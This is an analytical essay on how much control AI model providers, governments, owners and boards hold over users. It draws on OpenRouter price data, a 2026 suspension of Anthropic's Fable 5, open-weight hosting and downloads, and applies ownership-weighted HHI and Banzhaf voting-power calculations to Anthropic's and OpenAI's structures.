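Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same open-weight model on OpenRouter, an API marketplace, and found that a host with a 10% lower price handled about 11% more tokens. This is a surprisingly weak response to price, since almost everyone would probably choose the cheapest host if the product were identical. But hosts differ in speed, and some are more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model. Some of the response may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, because the software can choose a host for them.

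Customers seem to respond far less to price differences between models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and concluded that closed providers keep their pricing power for important work. But better models tend to cost more and attract more use, which hides some of customers' sensitivity to price. Demirer and colleagues' estimate roughly doubled, from 5.5% to 10.8%, when they looked only at price differences within each model.

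These figures don't quite measure what the withdrawal test is about. A firm might ignore a 10% discount because it has no good alternative, or because the saving isn't worth a week of an engineer's time. In the second case, it could still move quickly if its provider closed. A substitute can also restrain a provider even when nobody switches. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored API prices in China since early 2025, even for customers who never moved to it.

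Individual users often have a second provider already. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 people who use chat assistants, 82.4% had used at least two in the previous six months and 52.9% at least three. The respondents were unusually interested in technology, so the survey can't show how much OpenAI's and Google's billion users overlap.

### Room at the rivals

Limited spare capacity can reverse the result of the opening example. Suppose every provider could handle a fifth more work than it does now. If the provider with half the market left and its computers stood idle, the others could take on only another 10% of the market. Those customers would lose 5% of the value they get from AI, and the remaining 40% of the market would have no AI. The total loss would be 40.5% instead of 2.5%. If the provider with a tenth of the market left instead, the loss would still be 6%, because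 its rivals could absorb all its customers.

A shortage of this kind is plausible. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computers, and if either withdrew, the owners could rent the machines to a rival or run another model on them. The loss would then shrink towards 2.5% as the rival took over the machines. If Google withdrew, it could withhold its own chips from rivals, so the shortage might last longer.

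The programming company Windsurf ran short of capacity in June 2025. Anthropic had given it less than a week's notice before cutting off nearly all its direct supply of three Claude models, according to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). At the time, OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of computing power.

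Windsurf already bought the same three models from other hosts, so it had an equally good substitute, but those hosts didn't have enough capacity at such short notice. Windsurf removed direct access for free users, warned that others might have problems for a while, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an alternative. Free users could still use Claude through their own Anthropic accounts. About six weeks later, all paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. The statement doesn't show how many customers Windsurf lost in the meantime, but it does show that the loss of access mainly affected free users.

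The length of the interruption matters as much as the quality of the substitute. If the provider with half the market withdrew, and its customers went without AI for a month before switching to the substitute that is 95% as good, the loss would be 50% over the first month but about 6.5% over the first year. A withdrawal figure therefore needs a stated period.

Short outages mostly measure whether customers have prepared. Few would rewrite their software because a model was down for an hour, and many would wait. OpenRouter lets developers name a fallback model in advance, so their applications can switch automatically. An outage can show how many customers have set up a fallback, but not how well the others would cope with losing the provider permanently.

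### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The best natural experiment so far began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. After learning of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew them from everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Martin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that US export controls had until then mainly targeted chips and other hardware.

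Customers had almost no time to prepare. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a message every minute, and the model stopped working at 9:59pm. In the error message, Anthropic told users to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, its next best available model.

Most Fable 5 users seem to have switched to another model when it was suspended. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked the GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) of 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of these requests named it. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8.

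Hua then compared the share of pull requests that projects accepted, or "merged", within seven days, using as a control group 8,908 programmers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Projects had merged about 93% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests before the model came out, so by this measure its withdrawal reduced their output by about 1.5%, and probably by no more than 5%. They also opened pull requests at a similar rate, 4.8 a day before the release and 5.0 during the suspension.

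This suggests that Opus 4.8 was a good substitute for everyday programming, but merging is a crude measure of value. In a sample of about 2,000 of the proposals, the people who submitted them merged 95% of the accepted ones themselves, so perhaps nobody else judged the work. The merge rate was also already so high that a better model had little room to raise it. And three days was too short for most people to build anything that required Fable 5.

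A larger problem for measuring control is that Opus 4.8 also belongs to Anthropic. The suspension removed one model but left Anthropic and its computers in place. If Anthropic had closed, these programmers would have lost Opus 4.8 too. Hua's shares also seem to cover only pull requests that credit Claude, so they can't show how many users switched to a rival.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) looked for such a move in OpenRouter's traffic. Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% in the last full week of the suspension, while the share of GLM, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from almost nothing to 6.7%. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the suspension began, at a tenth of Fable 5's price, so GLM might have grown anyway. Anthropic's share had been 19.1% before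 Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's traffic was about a fifth higher at the end of the suspension than before the release, because OpenRouter was growing.

The same data show how fast an aggregator's customers can switch models. Daily traffic to the older GLM-5.1 rose from 50 billion tokens on 15 June to 345 billion on 17 June, then fell to 67 billion by 19 June as GLM-5.2 replaced it. It isn't clear whether people or automated software made these changes.

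Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, but only 26.9% of the programmers' pull requests named it in the following two weeks. A new safety filter blocked more harmless programming requests and passed them to Opus 4.8, and subscribers could now spend at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 before paying extra. Willison reported that Fable ranked only third among Anthropic's models by spending among Ramp's customers in July, and thought its price was the reason. On 12 July, Willison also wrote that OpenAI was winning users because nobody knew how long Anthropic's subscribers would keep Fable. If that is right, even an involuntary withdrawal can reduce a provider's control by giving customers a reason to find alternatives.

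### When one order removes several providers

The US government also delayed the wide release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, according to Techzine's *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way*. Customers waiting for a rival to Fable 5 therefore depended on the same government for both models.

Adding up the results for single providers can badly understate this kind of control. Suppose two American developers each have 40% of the market, each is 95% as good as the other, and the best alternative to both is 60% as good. If one left, users would lose 0.4 × 0.05 = 2%. If both did, they would lose 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, which is eight times the sum of the separate losses. A government that could stop both would therefore have a great deal of control, even though each developer has little because its users could switch to the other.

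For a customer outside the United States, the relevant substitute is the best model that the US government can't withdraw. That is usually a Chinese open-weight model, so their lag of four months or more is a better guide to this customer's exposure than the near-tie between Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What a developer gives up by releasing its weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer cut off the model's users, but the companies that own the computers still can, because few users could run a large model themselves. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the model fills 1,400 gigabytes, so just holding it would take at least 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

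Most users therefore need a host, which can close their accounts or raise its prices. They have some protection because another company can host the same model, but in late 2025 Demirer and colleagues found 137 open-weight models on OpenRouter with only one host and 32 with two. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats heavy use of a model with few hosts as a sign of concentration risk. The risk is smaller than for a closed model with one host, because any company with enough chips could start offering the open model without asking permission. But that takes time, and if chips are scarce, their owners decide who can become a host.

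Two hosts of the same model may also offer different services. A host can limit how much text the model accepts, or store its parameters less precisely to save memory, which can change the model's answers. A customer that switches hosts may therefore need to rerun its tests.

An open-weight developer keeps its power over future models. If every open-weight developer stopped releasing models and the closed frontier continued to rise by 14 points a year, the 8-point gap between open and closed models would grow to 22 points within a year. The open models already released would work as well as before but would be a much poorer substitute for the new closed models.

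### Downloads of open-weight models

Nobody has a full record of who uses open-weight models, so the largest study of their popularity counts downloads instead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from the website Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025.

Longpre and colleagues tracked the HHI and the Gini coefficient for models, developers and countries, and found that concentration fell and then began to rise again at all three levels. In 2021, the HHI was about 3,000 for developers and 6,000 for countries on the usual 10,000-point scale. (The paper lists the two values in the opposite order, but grouping developers by country can't lower an HHI, so the higher one must be for countries.) Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads in this period. After the image generator Stable Diffusion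 appeared in 2022, thousands of hobbyists began publishing their own versions of models, and concentration fell sharply, especially in early 2024. The fall was clearest in the HHI, as one would expect when many small developers enter. Concentration rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen became popular.

The shares listed for the year to August 2025 give a rough estimate of the latest HHI. The ten leading accounts had 53.4% of downloads of recent models, and their squared shares add up to 463. No other account had more than 2.2%, so the rest can add at most 46.6 × 2.2 ≈ 103. The HHI was therefore between about 460 and 570, equivalent to some 20 equal accounts. It may not be strictly comparable with the 2021 figure, because the HHI depends on who gets credit for a download. The top account, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which converts other developers' models into formats that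 run on ordinary computers. Crediting the original developers instead would change the shares.

Downloads are a poor measure of use because a host can download a model once and serve it to a million customers, and a hobbyist can download ten models and never open them. Software also downloads models automatically, as when the testing system of a popular program for running models repeatedly fetches an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues tried to correct for these problems by counting one download per user per day, dropping models with fewer than 200 downloads, and for many results counting only downloads within a year of a model's creation. They still call downloads a proxy at best, and recommend using them to follow trends rather than to measure concentration precisely.

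The models people download are also mostly unlike the ones that businesses rent. Half of the downloads in 2025 were of models with fewer than about 406 million parameters, several thousand times smaller than Kimi K3. Many of these models sort text or images and can't hold a conversation, so they couldn't replace Claude for someone who lost access to it.

The withdrawal test also applies to Hugging Face itself. If the site closed, models already downloaded would still work, but anyone who needed a new copy would have to find another source.

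### Capability without a market

Some of the most capable models have almost no market share because few people can use them. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is on general sale, while Mythos 5.2 is open only to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research.

A general capability score can't distinguish Mythos from Fable, because they differ in what Anthropic lets each customer do. Describing the earlier versions, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model, while Fable 5 offered no unique ability to attack. Fable's filters pass some requests to a weaker model, so a user can lose access to the best model for one question and regain it for the next.

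The withdrawal test understates Anthropic's control over Mythos, partly because it counts only the value to users. A model that finds security flaws also protects people who have never used it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June. When the suspension came, over a hundred technology executives complained to the government that it had taken the best models away from defenders.

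Second, the test leaves out those who never had access. For them, one can reverse it and ask how much they would gain:

cost of exclusion = 1 − (value of the best model they can get / value with the restricted model)

If a security firm could find 40 flaws a month with a model on general sale and 100 with a restricted one, being denied the restricted model would reduce the number it could find by 60%. The reduction would be the same even if the restricted model had no market share.

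On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Smaller-scale research would continue. If rivals keep releasing models during the pause, Anthropic's position in public rankings will fall, even if its best internal model is further ahead than before.

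Outsiders can't easily check for such a lead. Epoch AI's table of models lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, which was unreleased in May 2026, without a score. For a model like this, outsiders can't calculate the capability gap or the cost of exclusion without the developer's help.

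## Shareholdings, votes and contracts

The withdrawal test assumes that a provider's rivals are independent of it. Amazon and Google both sell models that compete with Anthropic's Claude, but they also own more than a quarter of Anthropic, rent it computers and resell its models. The test also does not identify who inside a company would decide to withdraw a model.

### Who owns the two leading developers

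Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its owners are fairly well documented. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes the two companies' stakes from the final prospectus. Seven chip and cloud companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026).

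OpenAI's ownership is harder to check. The company submitted its prospectus confidentially in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that Microsoft owns 27% and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26%. OpenAI announced those percentages in October 2025. It has sold new shares since, and in February 2026 it announced large investments from Amazon and Nvidia, so both percentages are probably lower now.

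| Investor | In OpenAI | In Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025 | Part of the $26 billion private sale |
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion, announced February 2026 | 14.6%, or 23.6% if it converts all its notes |
| Google | None announced | 13.4% |
| Nvidia | $30 billion, announced February 2026 | At least 0.9% |

Three of the four investors therefore have money in both developers.

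Even these percentages depend on which shares are counted. Amazon's 1.94 billion Anthropic shares are 14.6% of about 13.3 billion. But Lichtenberg also gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, of which Amazon has 10.7%. The larger total presumably includes shares that Anthropic may still issue to employees and lenders. The difference between the two totals might explain how Amazon can hold 14.6% when its notes convert only while its stake is at or below 12%.

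Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes except where the law requires them. The shares become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

### What the contracts add

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The Commission had ordered the companies to hand over documents. Staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity, rights to some of the developers' revenue, and certain rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. Staff warned that such deals could limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it more costly for developers to change clouds, and give the investors sensitive information about the developers. Staff did not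 decide whether the deals were illegal.

Contracts can change much faster than shareholdings. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 and that OpenAI's API would remain exclusive to Microsoft's cloud. Six months later the companies renegotiated, and Microsoft lost a good deal of control without selling any shares. It kept its licence, but the licence was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud.

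Anthropic published some of its contracts with its prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out. The chip company Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt instead of cash for chip rent. The debt normally carries 9% interest, or 13% if it is issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Such terms can let a lender put pressure on a company even if the lender has no votes.

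Resellers can also have power over an AI company. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue through the cloud companies' marketplaces between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that selling this way lets the cloud companies see its prices and terms, and that they may put their own need for computing power ahead of Anthropic's. Anthropic depends on Amazon for both supplies and sales, which in Emerson's terms gives Amazon power over Anthropic, whatever kind of shares Amazon holds.

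### Adding shared owners to the concentration index

An owner of two competitors gains little when one takes customers from the other. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop extended the HHI in 2000 to allow for this. Their modified index is

MHHI = Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼ sₖ × (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ) / (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ)

Here sⱼ and sₖ are the market shares of firms j and k in percent, βᵢₖ is the fraction of firm k's profits that goes to investor i, and γᵢⱼ is investor i's share of the control over firm j. The sum covers every pair of firms, including each firm paired with itself. When j and k are the same firm, the ratio is 1, and these terms add up to the ordinary HHI. For two different firms, the ratio is how much firm j's managers value a dollar of firm k's profit compared with a dollar of firm j's, assuming they weight each investor's interests by that investor's control over firm j.

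Suppose two firms each have half the market. One investor owns 10% of both, and everyone else owns a tiny stake in only one of them. If control is proportional to shares, the investor contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the top of the ratio and 0.01 to the bottom. A tiny holder contributes nothing to the top, and a tiny fraction multiplied by itself to the bottom. As the small stakes shrink, even the sum of those contributions approaches zero. The ratio is then 0.01/0.01 = 1, and

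MHHI = 2,500 + 2,500 + 2,500 + 2,500 = 10,000

The index has doubled from 5,000 to the score of a monopoly.

Critics find this implausible. The owners of 90% of each firm would gain if their firm took customers from the other, yet the formula assumes that managers ignore all of them. The size of the shared stake also cancels out of the formula, so an investor with 1% of both firms would produce the same 10,000. Different assumptions about control give very different results.

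| Who holds the other 90%, and who has control | Weight on the rival's profit | MHHI |
|---|---|---|
| Countless tiny holders; control proportional to shares | 1 | 10,000 |
| Nine holders with 10% each; control proportional to shares | 0.1 | 5,500 |
| Holders who act together as one bloc; control proportional to shares | 0.012 | 5,061 |
| Anyone; the shared investor has no control | 0 | 5,000 |

Economists also disagree about the evidence that shared ownership affects prices. In 2018 José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that it had raised US air fares by 3–7%. O'Brien himself had objected to this kind of study in a 2017 paper with Keith Waehrer. The modified index is calculated partly from market shares, which respond to many of the same changes in cost and demand as prices do, so the index and prices can move together even if shared ownership has no effect.

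The formula is easier to apply to Google and Anthropic, because it is clear who has the votes. Google receives 13.4% of Anthropic's profits, so it should give a dollar of Anthropic's profit a weight of 0.134. Google has no vote in Anthropic, so Anthropic's managers should give Google's profit no weight. In Menlo Ventures' survey, Anthropic has 55% of API spending and Google has 9%. The stake therefore adds 0.134 × 55 × 9 ≈ 66 points to an HHI of about 4,070, while a full merger would add 2 × 55 × 9 = 990.

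If Google had the same 13.4% but complete control of Anthropic, it would gain a whole dollar from every dollar of profit it moved to itself, and lose only 13.4 cents. Anthropic's managers would then have to value Google's profit at 1/0.134 ≈ 7.5 times their own, and the increase would be

(0.134 + 7.46) × 495 ≈ 3,760

That is nearly four times the effect of a merger. Whether the shares carry votes therefore matters far more here than how many shares Google has. The calculation covers only Google's incentive to compete less hard, and leaves out what Google could do to Anthropic as its cloud provider.

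### Why 50.1% of the votes can be all of the power

A share of the votes is a poor measure of power, as the lawyer John Banzhaf showed in 1965 with the county board of Nassau, New York. North Hempstead had 21 of the board's 115 votes, but a motion passed if any two of the three members with the most votes supported it, and failed otherwise, so North Hempstead's votes could never change the result.

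The Banzhaf index measures voting power by considering every way the voters could divide between yes and no. A voter is decisive in a given division if changing that one vote would change the result. A voter's index is the number of divisions in which that voter is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all voters. If three shareholders have 49%, 49% and 2%, any two of them can win, so each has a third of the power. If one shareholder has 50.1%, that shareholder is decisive every time and has all the power, however many people share the remaining 49.9%.

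Anthropic's structure contains exactly this split. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One per share |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
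| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each in the IPO, as Anthropic (2026) announced at the closing. They paid about $93.5 billion in total. These shares have no Banzhaf power as long as the founders agree.

The equity that Anthropic's founders own is a poor measure of their voting power. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, which gives them roughly 13% of the company in total. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. They would then own about 2.5% but still have 50.1% of the votes, because the Class F share is separate from their own shares and Anthropic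 cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.

The founders' company decides by majority, so four of the seven founders are enough, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the Class A votes. This can't happen on a yes-or-no question when all seven vote, but if one left, the other six could split three against three, and the Class A holders would break the tie. The Class A holders as a group would then in effect be the seventh voter, so they would go from having no power to having a seventh of it, as much as each remaining founder.

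The founders would still hold some of that power because they own Class A shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke, according to Rijo. The Class F share lapses if the number of founders still at the company stays below three for 90 days. With three founders left, two could direct the share if the majority rule still applied.

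Banzhaf's method also does little to fix the problem with the modified HHI. If thousands of tiny shareholders vote independently and at random, as the method assumes, their votes nearly always split almost evenly. An investor with 10% then decides almost every vote and has nearly all the power, so the modified HHI is again close to 10,000. Real shareholders don't vote at random, and many follow the management's recommendation or don't vote, which can leave the managers with more control than any owner.

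### When different people decide different things

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the founders' 50.1% and the trust's majority of the board are not shares of the same vote, so it is a mistake to add them or ask which is larger. The founders win general shareholder votes, and the trust chooses most of the directors. Each has 100% of the Banzhaf power over its own kind of decision.

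Suppose the founders wanted to keep selling a model and the trust wanted to withdraw it. Shareholders would not normally vote on this. Executives would decide, and the board could overrule or replace them. The trust could replace most of the board, but it has no authority over daily management or strategy, so its influence would depend on whether the directors it chose agreed with it and, if not, how quickly it could replace them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), published shortly before the filing, credits the trust with more power, including the ability to stop company decisions.

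Someone may also be able to change the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. On that reading, the trust has less power today than its board majority suggests, and will gain power as founders leave, without gaining votes.

An empty chair can matter as much as a share class. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the board had seven seats in early October, before the IPO. The trust elected four directors and other shareholders elected three, but one of the trust's seats was vacant, and the chief executive could break ties. With seven directors, each would have had a seventh of the Banzhaf power, or 14%. With six, the chief executive was decisive in 20 of the 32 ways the other five could vote, and each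 of the others was decisive in 8. The chief executive's index was therefore

20 / (20 + 5 × 8) = 33%

The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but the directors it had chosen were not a majority. If the three directors it had not chosen voted together, they would win every vote, because Amodei was one of them.

### A board that won the vote and lost

OpenAI's structure is simpler. The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the board, although Microsoft has a slightly larger stake, according to Pritchard. The Foundation has all the Banzhaf power over the choice of directors with about a quarter of the shares. Anthropic's founders and its trust share the equivalent power, so formal control is more concentrated at OpenAI.

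An earlier version of this arrangement failed when it was tested. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board, which then answered to no shareholders, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and that most of the directors who had fired him left. Over 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs but had no seat on the board.

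A voting index would have given the directors all the power over Altman's job, and Microsoft and the employees none. Emerson's theory fits the case better because the directors depended on employees whom they could not replace and who could easily find work elsewhere. The directors could legally refuse to rehire Altman, but doing so might have left them in charge of an almost empty company. Anthropic's trust could face the same difficulty if it ever opposed both the founders and the staff.

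### Tracing control through chains of owners

Many shareholders are companies with shareholders of their own. The best-known attempt to follow such chains is *The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011), by Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston. They took 43,060 transnational companies from a 2007 database and traced their owners, their owners' owners, and so on. In simplified form, they calculated each owner's control as

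cᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ (vⱼ + cⱼ)

where Cᵢⱼ is the fraction of company j that owner i controls, vⱼ is the value of company j, and cⱼ is the value of everything that j controls in turn.

Suppose an investor owns 60% of a cloud company worth $200 billion, which owns 60% of a developer worth $100 billion. If control is proportional to shares, the cloud company controls $60 billion of the developer, and the investor controls 0.6 × (200 + 60) = $156 billion. If a majority owner has complete control, the investor controls the whole $300 billion. When companies own parts of each other, the formula can count the same value repeatedly, so Vitali and colleagues had to correct for these ownership loops.

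"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the value of all transnational companies. A core of 147 companies, most of them financial, held nearly 40%, and its members held almost all the control over the core itself.

The main objection is that owning shares is not the same as controlling a company. When the study appeared, the complexity researcher Yaneer Bar-Yam pointed out that fund managers hold most shares and may or may not influence the companies they invest in. A dense web of shareholdings also does not show that the 147 companies act together. Some of them compete fiercely, and when Lehman Brothers, a large shareholder in the data, collapsed the year after the data were collected, the others did not save it.

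The objection is especially strong for AI developers, because so many of their shares have no votes. A calculation proportional to shares would give Amazon and Google 28% of the control over Anthropic, while one based on votes would give them none.

Nobody has yet traced AI companies' owners in this way. Cen and colleagues include investments and ownership in their map of the industry, but they use public documents instead of commercial databases such as PitchBook, so that anyone can check their results. A press release may announce an investment without giving the percentage stake or the votes that come with it. Researchers can now take both from Anthropic's prospectus, but they would have to guess OpenAI's percentages until it publishes one.
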